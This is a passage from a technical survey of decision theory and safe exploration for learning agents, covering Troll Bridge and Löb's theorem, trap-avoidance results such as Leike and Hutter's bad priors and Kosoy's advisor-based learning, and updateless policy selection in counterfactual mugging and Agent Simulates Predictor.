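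The main problem is that an agent that reasons about proofs may stop crossing even if it started with a good estimate. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, for any statement S in the language of Peano arithmetic, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S.

The theorem is surprising because it means that if Peano arithmetic proved "if S has a proof, then S is true" for every S, as we might expect, it could prove every statement, including 1 + 1 = 3. To prove the theorem, take a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then S is true". (Logicians know how to build sentences that refer to themselves in this way.) Suppose L has a proof. That proof can be checked in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic can prove both L and "L has a proof", and together these give a proof of S. We assumed that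 if S has a proof, then S is true, so S is true. So if L has a proof, then S is true. This is what L amounts to, so we have proved L, and S follows.

In Troll Bridge, let S be the statement "if the agent crosses this round, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S, and the agent has found it before this round.
2. The agent's beliefs respect the proofs it has found, so it expects about 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying. It won't choose to cross.
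3. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores, so S is true.

The agent has proved that if S has a proof, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S. Once it finds this proof, it crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time it crosses.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a version of this argument for agents that use logical inductors. Such an agent might cross safely thousands of times, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. Its new belief is true, because from then on it crosses only when it explores. Yet it could have kept earning 1 per round by ignoring the proof.

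The size of the possible loss makes no difference. Suppose an explosion left the agent with 0.49 instead of 0, only 0.01 less than it would get by staying. It would still refuse to cross, because the agent is certain that the bridge will blow up if it does. If it thought an explosion unlikely, we would expect it to accept a small chance of losing 0.01 for a good chance of gaining 0.5.

### How secure is the argument?

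Demski presents this as a sketch and says he hasn't checked it in detail. It applies only from some late round onwards, when the inductor's beliefs are close enough to being logically consistent. It is unclear how late that round is, or what would happen if a trader with most of the market's money kept betting that crossing was safe.

Another possible objection is that Löb's theorem is about everything a formal system can prove, whereas a real agent can search only finitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) weakens this objection by proving a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. But this result alone doesn't establish the Troll Bridge argument, whose second step also depends on how quickly the agent's beliefs respond to a new proof.

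Relying on probabilities instead of proofs doesn't let an agent escape the Troll Bridge argument. The agent there already uses probabilities, and the argument works as long as they are consistent with the proofs it has found. Probabilities have helped with a related problem, the question of when an agent would choose to keep its own way of making decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle there for agents that had to prove that their actions met some standard. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

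That requirement is also part of Eisenstat's solution to the 5-and-10 problem. Giving proved statements a probability of 1 protects the agent from the wealthy trader, but it also supports the second step of the Troll Bridge argument. An agent whose beliefs followed logic more loosely might never complete the argument and would keep crossing. Demski considers this remedy unprincipled. An agent that aims for accurate beliefs should bring its probabilities into line with what it has proved, yet doing so would make its decisions worse.

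### Is Troll Bridge a fair test?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is unfair because a similar troll could defeat almost any algorithm that explores. For example, some algorithms give a bonus to actions they know little about, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing was large. Even a person might fail if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought, "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens." Randomised experiments are one of the main ways to learn about causes, so we shouldn't expect an agent to do well in an environment that punishes them.

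The post initially made an exception for Thompson sampling. In this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, so there is no separate exploration step for the troll to detect. A commenter replied that the agent still randomises, and the post's author agreed that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the agent's top-ranked action.

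This is a good defence of the learner that starts with a low estimate and gets punished for every experiment. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers making that case harsher by also punishing any agent that crosses without a record of successful crossings. No learner could then build such a record, so failing to cross would hardly be a fault in its reasoning. The defence works less well for the agent that finds the proof, which already has a long record of safe crossings and could go on crossing. It stops because of an argument about itself, and that argument is correct only because the agent acts on it.

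The agent could also stop exploring at the bridge. The troll would then have nothing to punish, and an agent with a good starting estimate would cross safely. But the agent explores to protect itself against persistent false beliefs, and it would lose that protection. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* thought an agent might be able to explore in general and still recognise cases like Troll Bridge where it should stop, but nobody in that discussion offered a rule for identifying such cases.

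### Predictable exploration

A more direct way to deal with misleading experiments is to let others see them coming. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) suggests exploring according to a schedule that the rest of the environment can predict. The agent would then learn what happens when others expect its action. In Garrabrant's second game, a predictor that could foresee every experiment would give the agent 0.105 for trying 5 and 0.010 for trying 10, so it would learn to take 5. (Garrabrant describes such a predictor, but his post says that the agent would converge to 10. This must be a slip, since he also says that trying 5 is rewarded and trying 10 is punished.)

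The proposal has two problems. If the agent's own inductor can also predict the schedule, it can predict which action the agent will take in each round. Contracts on the other action are then certain to be void, and the false estimates of the 5-and-10 problem can return. Opponents can also exploit predictability. An agent that predictably cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma encourages the other player to defect, so it would learn from its experiments that cooperating earns 0.

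To deal with opponents, *Predictable Exploration* proposes trying out policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates the other player's probability of cooperating and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose it adds 0.05 and its estimates are accurate. With the payoffs above, an opponent that cooperates with probability q earns 1.1 + q on average, as long as q is at most 0.95. Always defecting earns the opponent 1.10, while cooperating 95% of the time earns it 2.05. Always cooperating earns it slightly less, 2, because NicerBot's own probability can't exceed 1. When two NicerBots meet, each tries to cooperate a little more than the other until both always cooperate.

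This works only if the other player takes NicerBot's response into account. Agents that have learned from unpredictable exploration, like the one in Garrabrant's prisoner's dilemma, will still defect. A more sophisticated opponent might also defect at first and hold out for a more generous policy. It could cooperate selectively to teach the agent which policies to use, as the optimizers in repeated games can.

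The proposed solution to the agent knowing its own schedule is to choose the policy using the inductor's prices from an earlier stage, when the inductor had done less computation. The inductor cannot predict the experiments at that stage, so contracts on every policy still count. Other agents that compute for longer can predict the experiments. It is hard to find a stage that is late enough for the prices to be sensible but early enough for others to predict the choice.

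*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* develops this method and finds that it handles the 5-and-10 problem, because the agent eventually gets accurate estimates for every policy it might use. The method doesn't solve Troll Bridge. Choosing from an earlier stage delays when the agent discovers the proof, but if that stage keeps advancing as the agent computes more, it will eventually include the proof, and the agent will stop crossing.

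## How should a learner act when mistakes cannot be undone?

In the problems of the last section, the agent lost at most one round's reward from a bad experiment. Other mistakes are permanent, such as a fatal error in surgery or a spacecraft crash. A trap is a state with low reward that the agent cannot leave. An agent that keeps exploring at random will eventually enter any trap that stays within its reach, so it needs a better way to decide what to try.

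### What one trial is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do in later choices because of what it learns now. Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. An unfamiliar one gives 0.8 per round with probability g and 0.2 per round with probability b. With probability t it is a trap, and the agent gets 0 in that round and forever after. One trial reveals which case holds.

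If the option is good, the agent keeps it and gains 0.3 per round. If it is poor, the agent loses 0.3 once and goes back to the familiar option. If it is a trap, the agent loses 0.5 in this round and every later one. With n rounds to come after the trial, the expected gain from trying is

(0.3g − 0.3b − 0.5t) + n(0.3g − 0.5t)

The first bracket covers the trial round. Over a long horizon the second term dominates, so trying pays only if 0.3g exceeds 0.5t.

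| g | b | t | Gain in trial round | Gain in each later round | Try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.01 | +0.125 | Yes, with even one later round |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.18 | −0.06 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.294 | +0.003 | Yes, with more than 98 later rounds |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −0.296 | −0.002 | Never |

Without traps, a long enough future justifies testing even a very unlikely improvement, as in the third row. The fourth row adds a 1% chance of a trap, so the test is no longer worth running, and a longer future makes testing even worse.

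The information is still valuable in the second row. If the agent could learn which kind of option it faced without trying it, it would gain 0.09 per round on average. Finding out by trying loses 0.15 per round, because the agent is stuck with the option if it turns out to be bad. The agent would therefore do better to learn about the trap in some other way. *Musings on Exploration* argues that this is often possible, since there is evidence elsewhere about most dangerous actions. For example, small nuclear tests in uninhabited places show what firing a whole arsenal would do.

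### Why scoring each round separately is not enough

Boundedly rational inductive agents and the logical-inductor agents of the last section choose actions by the reward they expect in the current round. *Musings on Exploration* points out that such a model cannot represent traps, because the harm from a trap comes in later rounds.

An agent of this kind sometimes explores too little and sometimes too much. In the first row of the table, it refuses the trial to save 0.01 and gives up 0.125 in every later round. Now suppose the trap gives a reward of 0.9 in the round when the agent enters it and 0 after that. With the probabilities in the second row, the unfamiliar option has an expected reward of 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.59 in the present round. The agent takes it, and has a 30% chance of receiving no reward in any later round. Adding forced exploration doesn't help, because the agent then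 tries the option whatever t is.

The mistake won't show up in the agent's later record either. Every option in the trap gives a reward of 0, so they are all equally good. The guarantee for boundedly rational inductive agents compares their rewards with what they could have secured in each round as it came, which in a trap is 0. To count the loss, we have to compare the agent's whole sequence of rewards with what it could have earned from the start.

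### No learner can avoid every trap

With that stricter score, no algorithm can succeed in every environment. Kosoy (2019) proves this in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with two environments. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 in every round, and action b leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell the environments apart before its first choice. If it starts with a with probability p, it enters the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in one of the environments its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

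Learning theorists usually avoid this problem. They may assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that it is reset to the start after each episode. Or they may compare the agent only with the best it could do from the state it has reached, so that falling into a trap no longer counts as a loss. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to meet such standards in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

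### Beliefs that prevent any learning

A Bayesian agent that cares about its whole future can weigh the risk of a trap as in the table, but it needs values for g and t. At first, it takes them from its prior, the probabilities it starts with.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves the result mentioned in the last section, that a bad prior can keep AIXI to a fixed course of action by making any deviation seem to risk hell. AIXI gives positive probability to every computable environment and maximises expected reward, with less weight on later rewards. We can scale this expected reward to run from 0 (no reward ever) to 1 (full reward forever). Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the weights on future rewards have a finite sum.

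According to their theorem, for any policy that a program can carry out and any small positive number ε, some prior makes following that policy the only optimal choice. This holds for as long as the policy's expected value under an ordinary prior stays above ε. The new prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability.

Leike and Hutter build the new prior from the predictions of the ordinary one. They define an environment, which we can call the punisher, that matches those predictions while the agent follows the policy and gives a reward of 0 forever after its first departure. The new prior puts weight 1/2 on the punisher and ε/2 on the ordinary predictions. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The punisher therefore keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε), and the value of departing is at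 most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any departure leads to a reward of 0 forever, so it will keep following any policy with a value above 0.01.

On a slot machine with several arms, such an agent can stay forever on any arm that ever pays. When predicting a sequence of bits, it can stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half right. Its forecasts of its own rewards still become accurate, because it only has to forecast the results of the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture of predictions.

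The theorem has exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward does learn to predict the bits, because possible later penalties don't affect its choices. A Bayesian agent also learns to act well if its planning horizon grows without limit and it knows that it can reach every state from every other.

A designer who favours short descriptions could still end up with the punisher's prior, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. *Musings on Exploration* argues that a prior favouring short descriptions will give a low probability to a law of nature that applies only when the agent does one particular thing, since such a law takes extra bits to describe. However, Leike and Hutter's theorem allows for an unlucky choice of language. Requiring that the language can imitate a standard one with few extra bits doesn't exclude the bad cases. With ε = 0.01,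 their bad language needs at most 7 extra bits to run any program written in the standard one. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

### The danger of trying everything

Forcing the agent to explore would correct this excessive caution, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that doing so can get the agent destroyed or incapacitated.

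An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero. Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent in a trap can satisfy them easily.

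Their theorem assumes "No Heaven" in the real environment, meaning that the agent's prospects do not approach those of receiving full reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1, either a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will cause the event or the event will become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, from some time on, no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would have at least some fixed positive chance of causing it.

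The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it keeps getting the chance to take some course of action but stops after n attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen and would give full reward forever after attempt n + 1. The agent must do nearly as well as possible in that environment too, and it can't rule out being there. So it can't stop after any finite number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 63% chance of being destroyed within 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance within 500.

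The theorem implies that the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of freedom to be safe from all harm. They accept that a chess program would lose nothing by being unable to destroy itself. A similar result applies to weakly optimal agents, provided that the opportunities arise in a positive share of rounds. The best-known agents with either guarantee explore enough to end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the No Heaven assumption.

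The theorem applies to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. An agent does not have to keep jumping off a roof if it can rule out environments where the thousandth jump leads to paradise.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that reasonably stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another action gives 0 at first and may start to give 1 from some unknown round onwards, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it never will. Each round's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the second action in round 0 has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent should explore. If it tries again in round 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is now 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should never try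 again, and it will miss the rewards if they start in round 1,000. An agent that is guaranteed to be optimal in the long run cannot make this kind of mistake, so it can never give up on any action for good.

### Maximising expected value over the whole future

This agent uses the first of three ways to act when traps are possible. It chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward under its own beliefs, so it explores only when it expects the benefit of the information to outweigh the risk. It is not guaranteed to avoid traps, and a prior like Leike and Hutter's can make it ignore excellent options.

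A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argues that we should only ask an agent to do as well as possible by our own beliefs, because whether a problem contains a trap depends on how we describe our uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If the outcome is truly random, A is the better choice. But if a hidden fact settles the outcome of each action, in some possible worlds A is a trap that a better-informed agent would have avoided. The agent should choose A under either description. On this view, we cannot design an agent that is almost certain to deal with every trap.

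The method also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to consider how each action would change its beliefs and all its later choices. The same commenter believes, though not with complete certainty, that no fast algorithm finds the best Bayesian policy even for finite lists of small problems. Posterior sampling, a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent keeps each sampled hypothesis for a while, is fast in such cases. But it ignores danger under the other hypotheses, so it can lead the agent into a trap.

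### Choosing for the worst plausible case

An agent that distrusts its probabilities can instead judge each option by its worst plausible outcome. In the example with the unfamiliar option, that option's worst outcome is 0 as long as the agent considers the trap plausible, so the agent stays with the familiar 0.5. That is the right choice in the second row of the table, but in the first row the agent gives up 0.125 per round.

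Infra-Bayesianism separates uncertainty to which the agent can assign probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for any particular probability. The agent averages over the first kind and takes the worst case over the second. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built and tested a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

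In one test, the first of two arms pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process chooses new probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. At worst, when the first arm is at 0.7 and the second at 0.4, it averages 0.3 less per round than the first arm would have paid. An agent that always took the first arm could average 0.5 less than the second would have paid. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, even if the first arm has paid better for a long time, because past rounds don't help predict the next one. The test compares it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, which is somewhat unfair to Bayesian agents. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior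 would also take the second arm.

Their other test is closer to a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. The greedy ones choose the arm with the highest expected reward, and the others use Thompson sampling.

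| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
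| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that each pull of the dangerous arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. Such a pull then yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior seem to have kept pulling the dangerous arm until the catastrophe happened, which has a 63% chance of occurring within 100 pulls.

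The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, but it had the advantage of not needing one. In the mostly safe worlds, it lost about 0.4 per round to protection it rarely needed. If an agent had to stay with one arm, being cautious would lose it 0.4 per round in a safe world and save it 9.6 in a risky one, so it would do better on average by being cautious once the chance of a risky world exceeded 4%. A Bayesian whose prior on a risky world was well above 4% would therefore have avoided most of the damage too, even if that prior was far below 99%.

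Both tests use stateless problems, in which the agent's actions do not change its later options. The catastrophe is a very large loss that can happen again, but both arms remain available afterwards, whereas a real trap would take them away. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work, so their experiments do not yet show how an infra-Bayesian learner would handle a state it cannot leave.

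### Asking an advisor who knows the traps

A worst-case agent stays safe by giving up the information it would get from experiments. An advisor can supply some of that information without the risk. In Kosoy's model, the agent can let an advisor act in its place in any round, then see what the advisor did and what happened.

The advisor does not need to be very good. Kosoy calls an advisor sane if it never enters a trap and always has more than some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. Suppose the unfamiliar option has g = t = 0.3, and the advisor never takes it if it is a trap but takes it one time in five otherwise. Once the advisor takes it, the agent learns its reward and can adopt it if it is good. If the agent asks 20 times and the advisor never takes it, the probability of a trap rises from 30% to about 97%, and the agent can safely give up on the option.

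Kosoy's algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it samples a hypothesis from its posterior and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it has not discarded. If the advisor would never take the action under any one of them, the action might be a trap, so the algorithm asks the advisor instead. It discards hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold, since otherwise an unlikely hypothesis could make it ask forever.

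Let H be the agent's horizon, roughly the number of future rounds it cares about. Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of requests for help as H^(1/4). Regret per round therefore goes to zero as the horizon grows, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

The guarantee is informative only over long horizons. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and two actions, the advisor takes a best action at least 10% of the time, and recoverable mistakes lose little reward (1 on Kosoy's scale for this loss). If the unspecified constant in the bound were 1, regret per round over a horizon of H rounds would be at most about 86/H^(1/4). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret per round can never exceed 1, and the bound is informative only when H exceeds about 55 million. The algorithm may do much better than its bound. The guarantee also requires finitely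 many states and actions, a true hypothesis on the list, and parameters set in advance for a particular horizon.

### Combining pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case choice with an advisor, called a mentor. Their agent can consider an infinite list of models of the world. It keeps the models it currently finds most probable, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

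Left alone, this agent would hardly explore, so the mentor has to do it. In the first row of the earlier table, with β = 0.9, the agent ignores the 5% chance of a trap but still avoids the unfamiliar option, because in the worst remaining case trying it loses 0.3 and gains nothing. In each round, the agent draws at random a model of the world and a model of the mentor, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act if its own worst-case value is 0 whatever it does.

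Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the mentor always takes the unfamiliar option and that the mentor never does. It draws the good world half the time and a mentor who takes the unfamiliar option half the time, so it draws both together a quarter of the time. Only then does it expect more than 0.5. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the expected gain of 0.3 exceeds it 15% of the time. The agent therefore lets the mentor act in about 4% of rounds until it has learned what the mentor does.

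Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's prospects eventually match or exceed the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that has not happened before and that is simple enough for the agent's models to recognise. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

the agent never causes the event for the first time, although the mentor might. Here w is the prior probability of the true environment. The number c compares it with the prior probability of a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and pays 0 forever afterwards. As long as the event hasn't happened, no evidence can distinguish the twin from the truth. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the agent's models and makes the event look worthless. This twin works just like the punisher in Leike and Hutter's prior. There it kept an agent from learning anything,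 and here it keeps the agent from causing disasters that its designers never thought to describe, while the mentor prevents paralysis.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, the theorem guarantees 99% safety only if β is at least 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, since this raises the probability that the agent assigns to the true environment. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, which prevents good surprises as well as bad ones, so it can't discover an excellent option that the mentor always avoids. It can improve on the mentor in other ways. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to take the better one more than half of the time. The approach has two other drawbacks: the calculations are intractable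 except with very simple models, and the performance guarantee has no finite-time bound.

Cohen and colleagues tested another agent that relies on a mentor, called Mentee. It maximises expected reward without pessimism, and is more likely to defer the more it expects to learn. It too matches or exceeds the mentor in the limit while deferring less and less. They placed it in a grid of 100 squares, where some gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and about a fifth held traps that imposed a penalty of 30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three agents designed for long-run optimality, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred in about 7% of steps. Its exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own beliefs it can still generalise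 badly and walk into a trap.

### When no situation occurs twice

Kosoy's agent can learn about each state separately because there are only finitely many of them, but a doctor or a driver never meets exactly the same situation twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) allow infinitely many states and assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones, less reliably the less similar they are. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen. They prove that both the number of requests and the agent's regret, which compares it with the mentor, grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The mentor need not be perfect.

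When mistakes cannot be undone, a low average chance of catastrophe per round is not enough. If the chance in each of T rounds is 1/√T, it goes to zero as T grows, but at least one catastrophe becomes almost certain. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore shows how to make the total chance of catastrophe go to zero, without Bayesian inference. Its model covered only safety, and Plaut and colleagues build on it to obtain high reward as well.

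Their guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a state takes n numbers, the bound on regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one number, the agent needs 16 times as many rounds to halve the bound on its regret per round, and with ten, it needs about 4 million times as many.

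## Should an agent fix its policy early or wait until it knows more?

An agent that asks a mentor before acting benefits from waiting, because it learns which actions are safe. But learning can make an agent worse off when other agents respond to predictions of its behaviour, even if what it learns is true and learning it takes no time or resources.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. In the version in Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), the predictor asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

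½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Once the agent has seen tails, paying would only lose it $100, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. The predictor foresees this, so an agent that follows either theory gets nothing after heads. Before the toss, such an agent would pay up to $4,950 for a way to commit itself to paying after tails.

The coin can also be a calculation. Suppose the predictor picks a remote binary digit of π that neither side has computed, and forecasts then and there whether the agent would pay if the digit were 1. Later, it asks for $100 if the digit is 1 and pays out according to its forecast if the digit is 0. If the agent gives probability r to the digit being 1, the policy of paying is worth

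(1 − r) × $10,000 − r × $100 = $10,000 − $10,100r

A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 when the agent is 50% sure that it will have to pay, and still $910 when it is 90% sure. The value falls below zero only when the agent is more than about 99% sure. An agent that reconsiders its policy as it calculates will therefore favour paying until it has nearly finished, and then refuse.

In updateless choice, the agent avoids this by choosing a policy using the beliefs it held before the information arrived, and keeping to that policy afterwards. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which is based on this idea.

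Philosophers disagree about whether the refusal is a fault. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), one commenter points out that a "sophisticated" chooser, which plans around what it will later want to do, never intended to pay, so its refusal breaks no plan. Another answers that if such an agent could change its decision theory before the toss, it would switch to one under which it pays.

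### A bit the agent already knows

Garrabrant describes a related problem in which an agent earns less by choosing an action after learning a fact than by choosing a policy based on its prior beliefs. A bit b is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent learns b and then takes either 5 or 10. A much more powerful predictor can foresee the agent's choices, including its experiments, but doesn't know b. If b is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have taken 5 had b been 0, the agent gets a bonus of, say, 100.

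| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 5 if b is 0 and 10 if b is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The last policy is best, but the agent doesn't learn it. When b is 0, there is no bonus to win, so taking 10 looks better than taking 5. When b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0, so it takes 10 again and averages 10 per round. If it hadn't known b, it would have found by experimenting that taking 5 earned 55 on average, so knowing b lowers its average by 45 per round.

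Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer a question, and accept the social consequences, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players face the same problem with weak and strong hands.

A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior over b and using that to choose a policy. A logical inductor can't do this, because its prices don't come from updating a fixed prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that one substitute left the agent uncertain about which logical theory was true, when it needed to be uncertain about the results of computations. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) offers another substitute, but it assumes that the agent already has a reliable way to work out what it would have earned with a different strategy.

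### Choosing early and acting late

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses the inductor's own early beliefs in place of a prior. For decision number n, the agent does the following.

1. It runs its logical inductor for a short time, f(n).
2. It uses the prices at that point to estimate its utility given that it adopts each policy on a list, and adopts the best one.
3. It runs the inductor on to time n and feeds the new prices to the policy, which returns an action.

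A policy here is a program, such as one that takes whichever action looks best according to the later prices, or one that pays the predictor regardless of those prices. The agent can therefore use what it learns after time f(n), but only as its policy specifies.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose the digit takes longer than f(n) to compute. The early prices imply about a 50% chance that the digit is 1, so the agent adopts a policy of paying. It still pays at time n, even if it knows by then that the digit is 1. The method also gets XOR Blackmail right. Before any letter arrives, the agent can see that paying would not make termites less likely, so it adopts a policy of refusing.

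The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too quickly, the early prices will be inaccurate for most policies on it, and the agent will tend to pick policies it overvalues. Demski argues that a trader could profit by betting against all the policies near the top of the list, which would correct their prices, but the list must grow slowly enough for the trader to identify those policies in time. He thinks a suitable rate exists but doesn't work it out.

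### Agent Simulates Predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor, so before choosing, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor has predicted.

This advantage harms an agent that waits to choose until it knows the prediction. Whatever the prediction is, taking both boxes gains the agent another $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but it can learn that the agent always takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

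Under policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at time f(n), before it can calculate the prediction. If f(n) is early enough, the predictor has time to repeat this first stage and see which policy the agent adopted. The early prices reflect this, so the agent expects $1,000,000 from a policy of taking one box and $1,000 from a policy of taking both. It adopts the one-box policy and sticks to it even after calculating the prediction.

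The agent can also adapt to the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above that, which earns nearly $1,000,050 on average. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence in one-boxing, the agent should always take one box.

### How early is early enough?

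Whether policy selection works depends on f(n), the time at which the agent fixes its policy. If f(n) is too early, the policy rests on chaotic beliefs, because the logical induction criterion allows any prices on finitely many days. If f(n) is too late, the agent already knows the digit or the prediction and makes the choice that policy selection was meant to prevent.

For example, suppose an inductor's prices become sensible after 1,000 steps. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent uses sensible prices to choose its policies from the millionth decision onwards. But by then it also knows any digit that takes fewer than 1,000 steps to compute, and it will refuse to pay if a predictor uses such a digit as a coin. If f(n) is the number of digits in n, the agent stays ignorant of those digits for much longer, but it doesn't use sensible prices until decision 10^999.

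Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that wants to pay even when the digit is easy to compute has to take seriously other possibilities that a little more thought would rule out. He offers no principled rule for choosing f and calls policy selection "just a dirty trick". His results describe only what the agent does in the limit, which a slow f postpones. (Even in the limit, policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge.)

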